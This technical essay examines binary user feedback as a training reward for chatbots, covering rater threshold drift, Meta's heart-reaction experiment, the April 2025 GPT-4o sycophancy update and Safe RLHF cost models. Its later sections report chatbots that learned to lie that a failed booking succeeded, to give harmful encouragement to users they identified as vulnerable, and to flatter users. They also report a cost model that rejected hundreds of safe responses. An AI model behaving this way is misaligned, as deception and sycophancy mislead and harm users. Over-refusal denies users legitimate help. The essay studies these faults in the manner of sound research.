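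The ordinal method of Afsharrad and colleagues also learns thresholds from data, but it uses one set for all annotators. These thresholds divide the difference between two responses into grades such as "slightly better", so they don't show which responses an annotator considers acceptable.

### When one kind of item becomes rare

A correction for each rater would still fail if the rater's threshold moved during the work. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers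 had hardly changed.

Levari and colleagues found the same effect with faces and with proposals for scientific studies.

| Question | People | Judgements each | Share of blue, threatening or unethical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% → 6% |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% → 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to do this study? | 84 | 240 | 33% → 4% |

Judging the proposals was the task most like chatbot labelling, because students read a short text and approved or rejected it. A separate group had rated the proposals beforehand, so each had a fixed position on a scale from ethical to unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

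The effect persisted even when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. In another version, they asked two groups to answer consistently and also offered one of them a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The regression coefficient for the effect was 22 with neither measure, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with both. The bonus may therefore have reduced the effect, but the instruction alone did not. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

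Levari and colleagues report curves and coefficients but not how far the threshold moved along the scale, so we can't use their results to predict how much a chatbot's labellers would shift. The direction of the shift still matters, because labellers may start calling mediocre answers bad if the chatbot improves and bad answers become rare.

Suppose a typical answer has a quality of 0, the threshold is also 0 and s = 1, so half of labellers approve. A new version raises the typical quality to 1. With a fixed threshold, approval rises to 73%. If the threshold rises to 0.5, approval reaches only 62%, and a developer who tracks the rate will underestimate the improvement. Approval of an answer of quality 0.5 that both versions give falls from 62% to 50%, so pooling old and new labels mixes two standards. If the threshold always rose as much as the typical quality, approval would stay at 50%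 however good the chatbot became.

Ordinary users may shift where they draw the line less than the students did, because the students made hundreds of judgements in one session, while a user may rate a few answers a week. Paid annotators who work through long queues are in a situation more like the students'.

### How feedback moves the threshold

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without telling people whether each answer was correct. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed the results of 51 people. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case, so the shift was in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

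Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate by calling more dots blue. People with feedback learn that blue dots really are rare. Most of their mistakes now come from wrongly calling dots blue, so they become more cautious.

Users who rate answers with thumb buttons don't learn whether their ratings are correct, so those who rate many answers are more likely to find faults in acceptable ones as real faults become rare. An annotator who learns the correct label after every item may instead start to overlook faults. In both cases, the threshold for calling an answer bad depends on how often the model gives bad answers.

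Without feedback, everyone was free to define blue and their cut-offs varied, but feedback led them all to draw the line in about the same place.

The main argument for training annotators on calibration items, which have known answers, is that feedback can keep people from shifting where they draw the line. This effect can last after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded, in one session with feedback and one without. People who started with the session without feedback called more of the ambiguous shapes rounded as rounded shapes became rare. Those who had already done the session with feedback did not show this shift.

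But people can also carry a bias from calibration into later work. In the 2025 experiment on blood cells, Lyu and colleagues had novices look for abnormal cells. Twelve of them first received feedback while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, and they became reluctant to call a cell abnormal. After the feedback stopped and the share returned to 50%, their average criterion, which measures this reluctance, was still 0.89, where 0 is unbiased, and it showed no sign of recovering over the next 120 cells. An annotator who trains on a set with few bad answers could similarly be too lenient on a set with many.

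Written definitions seem to help less than feedback. Before the shape experiment, the researchers gave everyone descriptions and examples of the two categories, but people without earlier feedback still shifted where they drew the line. The examples were clear cases, which do little to show where the line is. Detailed guidelines that settle borderline cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test any.

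Developers can rarely give annotators feedback on every item, since a developer who knew all the correct labels wouldn't need annotators. Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that medical experts could receive feedback on a few cases with known answers, mixed into their normal work. They caution that the effect of occasional feedback is unknown and that the extra cases take time.

### How general the effect is

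Later work confirms the basic effect for colours, but it seems weaker in many practical tasks. In the blood-cell study, neither novices nor medical professionals shifted significantly without feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies, including one on spotting road hazards. Without feedback, people didn't overlook targets more often when the targets were rare, but they didn't reliably widen the category either.

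The 2025 study suggests that the category widens most when people have no clear standard for it. If so, a user's standard for a working program should be more stable than their standard for a charming poem. As a chatbot improved at both, the user's threshold would rise more for poems than for programs, so the reward's zero point would shift on one kind of prompt relative to the other.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal in judgement. They cite research that found it when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that social expectations affect it. They also trained a small neural network, with a single hidden unit, on sequences in which one category became rare. The network shifted in the opposite direction, recognising all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. This is a reason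 to check whether automatic judges overlook rare bad answers, though such a simple network shows little about how a large language model would behave.

### A fixed standard or what the prompt allows

The experiments so far varied the mix of items but kept the question the same. A chatbot user who asks for a limerick and then for tax advice may judge both answers by the same standard, or may judge each by what seems possible for that request.

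Range–frequency theory, one explanation of the shifts in category, also implies that a person's line can move as the other answers change. The theory, which Albrecht and Spektor discuss, holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best they have seen, and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. Suppose a person gives these two equal weight, approves anything that scores at least 0.5, and has seen answers ranging in quality from 0 to 10. An answer of quality 5 is in the middle of the range, so if half of the other answers are worse, it scores 0.5 and passes. If the chatbot improves until only 20% of the other answers are worse, but the range stays the same, the same answer scores 0.35 and fails.

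According to the theory, the range of items should matter as well as their frequency, and two experiments support this. Albrecht and Spektor report a 2022 finding by Levari that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme items. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) reports that the border between two colours shifts only partly with the range of colours people see. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports that frequency also changed how similar colours seemed to people who weren't assigning them to categories. The mix of items may therefore affect how different they seem from each other as well as where the threshold falls.

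These results suggest that people judge partly by a fixed standard and partly by comparison with the items they have just seen, which may differ from what they think a particular prompt allows. The evidence about prompts from the HelpSteer ratings is indirect. About a quarter of the variation in these ratings lies between prompts, whereas the average rating might have been about the same on every prompt if annotators had judged each answer only by what its prompt allowed. They may still have made some allowance for difficulty, but we can't tell how much from the ratings.

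A labeller who made allowances for hard prompts might mark the model's best attempt as good even if it was poor. This relative standard would have one advantage for training, because it would vary with the prompt, as the KL-optimal baseline does. But the labeller would be judging what seems possible for any assistant, while the baseline depends on what this model can do. The label would also no longer show whether the answer was acceptable in itself.

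### When users want different things

Correcting for how strict each person is assumes that people agree on which answers are better. Suppose one user approves of 90% of short answers and 40% of long ones, while another approves of 40% of short answers and 90% of long ones. If each user sees as many short answers as long ones, each approves of 65% overall, so a correction based on approval rates changes nothing. In their pooled labels, short and long answers also have the same approval rate, 65%. A reward model trained on those labels would score the two kinds equally, although each user clearly prefers one.

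*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* avoids a shared standard by training separate model components for each user. Its C-BPO method corrects for other people's writing that would also suit the user. The researchers tested it with other people who wrote like the target user, people picked at random, and people who wrote very differently. KTO and BCO, which lack this correction, did worse with similar writers than with random ones. Even with very different writers, both did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the user's own texts. C-BPO helped with all three groups, and most with the very different writers. It needed a larger correction for similar writers, as we would expect if more of their texts suited the target user.

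For one user, the threshold only has to stay the same across that person's prompts, which is a weaker requirement than agreement among all users. But the C-BPO experiments don't test even this, because nobody in them gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the labels record only who wrote each text.

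## What happened when user reactions were made a training objective

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on the reactions of ordinary users, and the results help to separate two faults in such data. First, equally good answers can get different reactions on different prompts, so the reactions have no common baseline. Second, people may approve of answers that don't benefit them.

Moving the reward's zero point does not fix the second fault, which is that users can approve of a worse answer more often than a better one. Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering answer to some question, and 60% approve of a frank one that would serve them better. If a developer subtracts the same amount from both scores, the flattering answer still leads by 20 points.

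### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal after comparing them with Meta's thumb buttons. They checked how each reaction was linked to whether a new user was still active in the second week, controlling for how much the person used the chatbot on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one. But people who already like the chatbot may both send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts would keep more users.

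The classifier for heart reactions, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, takes up to ten turns of a conversation as input. On 5,000 later conversations, it had an AUROC of 0.85. Meta then used it as one of three rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. The other two were reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert annotators' comparisons. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting chatbots, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

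| Weight on hearts | Live heart rate | Average predicted heart score | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 2.21% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (+9.7%) | 2.60% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (+28%) | 2.93% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the 28% rise, and just under 1% to 19% for the 9.7% rise. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. Even so, the larger rise is good evidence that training on binary reactions can produce more of those reactions.

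Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no fixed meaning because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, which makes its zero arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% into about 2%. The larger drop is easier to interpret as 0.25 points. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the gap is the same on every prompt, the baseline chatbot's answer would win 56% of comparisons with the most heavily trained one's. Han and colleagues suggest that some of the drop may have come from dividing the training among more goals, so it isn't clear evidence that hearts reward unhelpful answers.

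The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Both heart-trained chatbots ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for instance to a user typing gibberish.

### Where the goodbyes came from

The goodbyes seem to have started as a difference between prompts. Meta's training should have been safe from such differences because it kept the best of four answers to each prompt.

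Users often send a heart as a conversation ends, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Suppose a heart is twice as likely at the end of a conversation whatever the chatbot writes, and "bye" appears only there. Messages with "bye" would then get twice as many hearts even though the word has no effect on users. The classifier can see the earlier turns, so it could in principle learn that the timing matters and the word doesn't. But it would need examples of goodbyes in the middle of conversations, which a normal chatbot rarely produces. If it learns to score the word highly instead, it will rate a goodbye above a question even when the user has only just said hello. Han and colleagues give an example of this kind.

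Choosing between answers to the same prompt therefore removes an offset only if the reward model has learned it as a property of the prompt. Here the model apparently learned part of the offset as a property of the response, so the first fault led it to rank answers to the same prompt incorrectly.

The word "bye" accounts for little of the rise in hearts. In the most heavily trained chatbot, about two more messages in every hundred contained it. If each of these was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the heart rate by about 2%, out of a total rise of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a fault because a kinder reply to a lonely user may be a real improvement.

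The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where heart reactions were already common. If Han and colleagues measured the gains in percentage points, this is partly because the same relative increase adds more points where the starting rate is higher. A uniform 28% increase adds 0.14 points where the heart rate is 0.5% but less than 0.006 points where it is 0.02%. So we can't conclude that the chatbot improved more as a companion than as a programmer. Han and colleagues also found that their classifier was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and they warn that using it alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

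### What the 0.95 correlation supports

Han and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. They had ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live heart rate. With only ten versions, the usual 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 is useful to a company deciding what to release.

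This result is evidence that the classifier can compare models, not that it can compare prompts. If the classifier scored every coding answer 5 percentage points too high, each version's average would rise by the same amount, because each version answered the same prompts, and the correlation would still be 0.95. The correlation would also be unchanged if the classifier scored coding answers too high or too low relative to companionship answers by any other constant amount. The live tests have a similar protection, since random assignment gives every version about the same mix of prompts.

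The predictions also remained reasonably accurate after Meta trained chatbots to score highly on them. The classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the rate of heart reactions from live users rose by 9.7% and 28%, so both predictions were within the margins of error. Goodbyes also became more common. Training on a reward model that accurately predicts approval can still encourage behavior that users wouldn't want on reflection.

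In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from unpaired labels. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap shrank with more data. But this was an easier case than real clicks, because choosing a winner or loser at random gives every prompt an even chance of a good label. The prompt therefore can't help predict the label, as it can with real clicks.

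### Correct refusals look like failures

Users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is valid, so Meta's classifier learned to score valid refusals low. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward to address the problem. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both chatbots trained to earn hearts.

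The reward model in *WildReward* had the same weakness to a much greater degree. Its training data come from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and a language model rated each user's satisfaction based on their next message. The researchers found about 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected those labels. These cases were 0.3% of the 186,000 examples, but correcting them had a large effect on the smaller of the two models. The table shows how often that model preferred the right response in two safety tests.

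| Labels on justified refusals | Harmful request, should refuse | Harmless request, should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Left as users gave them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

With the users' own labels, the model preferred an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. The correction made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, raising the average of the two tests from 63% to 81%, but it also made the model favour refusals more, even for many harmless requests. The exact figures may be unstable, because a version that lacked both this correction and another data-cleaning step scored 39.7% on the harmful requests, better than the version that lacked only this correction.

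An offset can't explain this fault, because both tests compare two responses to the same request. The user who asked for something dangerous wanted the answer, and the label records that accurately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

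OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

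OpenAI attributed the episode only partly to the thumbs data. It published no weight for the new signal and no results from training without it. Meta's study is stronger evidence on causes because it changed only the weight on hearts. OpenAI also didn't explain how it turned thumbs into a reward, so we can't tell whether different standards on different prompts contributed. The behaviour it described fits the second fault better, since an agreeable answer can get more thumbs-ups than a frank answer to the same question. OpenAI was even less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

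Before release, OpenAI's tests on prepared questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its trials with users relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people will tend to do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

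### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI changed several things at once, so experiments on a single signal are valuable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, language models played the users and rated the chatbot's responses. The highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations became thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples for the next round.

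The training started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. In one setting, the simulated users wanted to hear that a harmful habit was fine, and within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure got poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The users in this second setting may have had ordinary standards. They approved because they didn't know the booking had failed, and using the same zero point for every prompt wouldn't have told them.

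Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of caution 80% of the time. A chatbot that always advises caution gets a thumbs-up in 79.0% of conversations. One that encourages only the vulnerable users and advises caution to everyone else gets 80.2%. The 1.2-point difference is hard to notice, but training still reinforces the behavior because the prompt includes the user's description, and encouragement is the best-rated response when that description fits a vulnerable user.

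The thumbs-up signal has both faults, because users apply different standards and some approve of what harms them. Correcting for each user's strictness would fix little, because the vulnerable users would still prefer encouragement.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. The trained models scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

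The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training will do if such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how common such users are.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used automatic classifiers to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming a user's story of persecution, declaring their partner toxic, or writing all their messages in a romance. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

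Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations flagged as moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This may be because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones, but they report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes that explanation less likely. Nobody rated an alternative answer to the same message, so we can't tell from the ratings whether users would have preferred the flagged answer to a better one.

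Some conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were again above average when users had come to hold a false belief, as we might expect from people who thought they had learned something true, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement. The low ratings are partly a result of the classification method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret before counting such a case.

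Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that did compare answers to the same prompt. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to pick the best. Having more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering picks. This reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so one trained on raw thumbs might pick differently. But the test does show that the higher ratings in the thumbs data don't necessarily carry over to every reward model.

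The same ratings show how much the zero point can shift. Of 563,612 rated interactions, 79.8% were positive, but the monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, the lowest and highest months, so the odds of a thumbs-up almost doubled in seven months. Claude may have improved, but the rated conversations also changed, with a smaller share about software and a larger share about personal matters. The raters may have changed too, and Sharma and colleagues can't separate these causes.

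A developer can correct for part of this by reweighting the ratings by topic, as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes. Suppose personal chats are 20% of conversations but half of the ratings, with 90% approval, and coding makes up the rest of both, with 60% approval. The raw approval rate is 75%, but weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 66%. The method assumes that, within each topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. Even if that holds, reweighting changes only the overall average, not the 90% and 60%, so it can't show whether people judge the two topics by the same standard.

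The way people give feedback also matters. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, *WildReward* found that 17% were negative about the previous answer, 1% were positive, and the rest expressed no clear view. In Claude's thumbs data, by contrast, praise outnumbered criticism 4 to 1. The datasets come from different chatbots and users, so the contrast isn't only between clicking and writing. But a cutoff set where praise and criticism are equal would fall at very different levels of answer quality in the two datasets.

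### The case for listening to users

User feedback can still be useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue for its value in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using experiments on written complaints. They asked language models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's complaint, then had another model judge whether each revision had dealt with the problem. In one test they planted errors in good answers and generated complaints about them, and in the other they used real conversations.

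| Reviser and data | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The only reviser that had seen the complaint had some built-in advantage, because the judging model checked whether the revision answered it. The planted errors are a better test because the researchers knew what was wrong. On those errors, people checking a sample mostly agreed with the judging model (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24.

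Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that language models can be poor substitutes for the user. They asked a strong model to choose the better revision in real conversations where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time when the large model had written the revisions and 54% when the small one had. A developer who replaces users with an automatic judge to avoid sycophancy may therefore lose information that only the users had.

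However, these experiments used the content of a complaint to repair one answer rather than turning feedback into a reward, and they left out positive feedback. Much of the negative feedback was also personal. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of a sample of its judgments. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. A developer could learn from the written complaint, but not from a thumbs-down, that the recipe shouldn't be marked down for everyone else.

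## Ways to fix the zero point

A developer can't tell from a thumbs-down which standard an answer failed to meet. To make the zero point more dependable, developers have tried replacing each user's idea of a passable answer with another reference, such as a written safety rule, another response or a fact that a program can check.

### Labels combined with comparisons

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model and a cost model on crowdworkers' judgments. The reward model learns helpfulness from comparisons alone. The cost model, C(x,y), learns harmfulness from comparisons and labels. Workers choose the more harmful of two responses to a prompt and mark each response safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 listed categories of harm.

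If y₁ is the more harmful response in a pair, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(x,y₂))

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The comparison term ignores any per-prompt offset, but the label terms don't. An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

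Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as further comparisons, each against a hypothetical response y₀ that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of exactly zero. Labeling y unsafe then means judging it more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(C(x,y) − 0) under the Bradley–Terry formula. Nobody has to write y₀, because the label already records the result of the comparison.

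This is the same formula as the threshold model with s = 1, so the imaginary response is equivalent to the labellers' threshold. Zero means the same thing on two prompts only if labellers apply the 14 categories equally strictly to both. The comparisons don't help with that, but they do help measure how far apart two responses are. Labels alone can't always show this, since a polite refusal and a rude one may both be labelled safe every time.

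Safe RLHF needs the zero point during training because it maximises average reward on the condition that average cost, plus a safety margin chosen by the developer, is at most zero. The weight on cost rises when the policy violates this condition and falls when it doesn't. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive weight did.

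However, the average cost can meet the condition even when some responses are unsafe. For example, with no margin, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one unsafe response with a cost of +5 meet the condition because their average cost is −0.4.

Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 2.5%, as judged by crowdworkers. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds put 85.8% of test responses on the correct side of zero. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising dangerous prompts, since the test pooled responses to many prompts. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less, which suggests that the comparisons add useful information beyond the labels.

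### A counterexample with five responses

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their example, two kinds of response are always labelled safe, but workers consistently judge one more harmful than the other. They fix the cost of the safer kind at C₁ = −0.9 and ask what cost C₂ the loss would give the other. With N comparisons and K labels, the terms that involve C₂ are

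−N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂)

Comparisons push C₂ up and labels push it down. The loss is lowest where the two forces balance:

K·σ(C₂) = N·(1 − σ(C₂ − C₁))

Five responses have five labels but ten possible pairs, so K = 5 and N = 10. Both sides equal 2.65 when C₂ is about 0.12. Pandit and colleagues round C₂ to 0.1 and conclude that the cost model would classify a response labelled safe as unsafe. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of labels, so the problem would get worse with more responses per prompt.

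The algebra is correct, but the example doesn't match Safe RLHF's published loss. That loss includes both responses' labels for every comparison, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the condition becomes σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), which gives C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45. The response stays on the safe side, as it would for any negative C₁.

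Fixing C₁ matters even more. If the model can move all the costs on a prompt up or down together, doing so leaves every comparison unchanged, so the labels alone determine their level at the minimum of the loss. There, the average of σ(C), the predicted chance of an unsafe label, must equal the share of labels that are unsafe.

In the counterexample, the predicted chances of an unsafe label are 29% and 53%, although every label is safe. Lowering both costs by 1 would fit the labels better and the comparisons equally well. Training a flexible model would push C₁ well below C₂ and both well below zero, which satisfies every judgment in the data. The problem arises only if something stops C₁ from falling, such as a penalty on large scores or a network too limited to fit the data.

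Labelling errors can cause a similar failure even in a flexible model. Suppose five responses to a prompt are all safe, but workers mistakenly mark each one unsafe 15% of the time. The predicted chances of being unsafe must then add up to 75% across the five. If comparisons consistently rank the responses and have a very large weight, they push the costs so far apart that nearly the whole 75% falls on the most harmful response, whose cost becomes +1.10, on the unsafe side. With most of the weight on the labels, all five costs would stay near −1.73.

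Reweighting the labels and comparisons can keep a safe response's cost below zero, and Safe RLHF's way of counting labels already has much of this effect. But reweighting doesn't determine which weights are right. If one set of costs explains both the labels and the comparisons, any weights give the same answer with enough data. The weights matter when the two kinds of judgment conflict, and the developer then has to decide which to trust more.

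Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model only on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They tested it on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. It accepted 786 responses, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were safe. Safe RLHF's own cost model accepted only 94, of which 86 were safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe responses.

This is strong evidence that a cost model's zero can be badly wrong on unfamiliar prompts, but weak evidence against comparisons, because the two models also had different training data. Pandit and colleagues attribute much of the error to words such as "lock picking" and "unethical", which raised the cost of harmless responses. A model trained on labels could learn the same association.

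### A safety threshold without safety labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps Safe RLHF's condition on average cost but drops the label terms from the cost model's training loss. The loss then uses only comparisons of harmfulness, so adding the same number to every cost would leave it unchanged.

The method trains a policy to keep its average cost below a threshold by a margin. It then tests the policy on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no policy. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the method won't return a policy whose average cost exceeds the threshold.

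The main comparison with Safe RLHF used five thresholds and a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Cost threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| High-confidence variant | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this single trial is not enough to establish a failure rate. In a separate experiment with a smaller model and a threshold of zero, the method had no failures in 30 trials. That is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, although a method with a true failure rate of 9% would have no failures in 30 trials about 6% of the time.

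The guarantee covers chance variation in the sample of prompts, but not errors in the cost model. Here, whether a policy passes depends on its learned cost, and the comparisons don't give a cost of 0 or −12 a fixed meaning. If 12 were added to every cost, a policy that just met a threshold of −12 would just meet a threshold of 0, and its responses would be equally harmful. The table shows that the new method can push the learned cost lower than Safe RLHF did.

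GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This supports the training method but does not show where the border between safe and unsafe lies. To give the threshold a meaning, Chittepu and colleagues could have people label responses at several cost levels and find the level at which half are unsafe.

### Comparisons across prompts

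Ordinary comparisons leave one unknown offset for every prompt. The offsets can be recovered if people also compare responses to different prompts:

P((x₁,y₁) beats (x₂,y₂)) = σ(r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂))

Raising every reward on x₁ by 2 now changes the predicted result, so the data contain information about the difference between the two offsets.

The developer can compare two prompts indirectly if a chain of comparisons connects them. If people compare a poem with a recipe and the recipe with a bug fix, the developer can work out how the poem relates to the bug fix. But if people compare coding prompts only with other coding prompts, and poetry prompts only with other poetry prompts, each subject keeps its own unknown constant. Long chains are also imprecise. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error over 100 links has a standard deviation of 5.

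Even when comparisons connect all the prompts, one constant shared by every prompt remains unknown. Thurstone and Jones used pairs of presents to find the same kind of constant. Cross-prompt comparisons therefore produce a common scale without a zero, and the developer still has to choose where to put it.

Comparisons combined with binary labels, though, could test whether the zero is shared. In the earlier example, one response has quality 3 and a threshold of 2, and another has quality 1 and a threshold of 0. Each gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time. If people compare the two by quality, the first wins 88% of the time, which means it is 2 units better. Since the thumbs-up rates are equal, the thresholds must also differ by 2.

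The test fails if people judge each response by what its own prompt requires. They would then choose each response half the time, which would add nothing to the labels. It isn't clear how a person would decide whether a limerick is better than an explanation of mortgage interest. A more specific question might help, such as which answer more urgently needs correcting, but the scale would then measure urgency.

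Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. The gaps in quality tend to be larger and easier to see. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a variance of 1, and the prompts' average qualities also have a variance of 1. The difference in quality between two responses then has a variance of 2 if they answer the same prompt and 4 if they answer different prompts. Annotators whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula would pick the better response 67.5% of the time within a prompt and 72.5% across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric, single-peaked distributions of quality.

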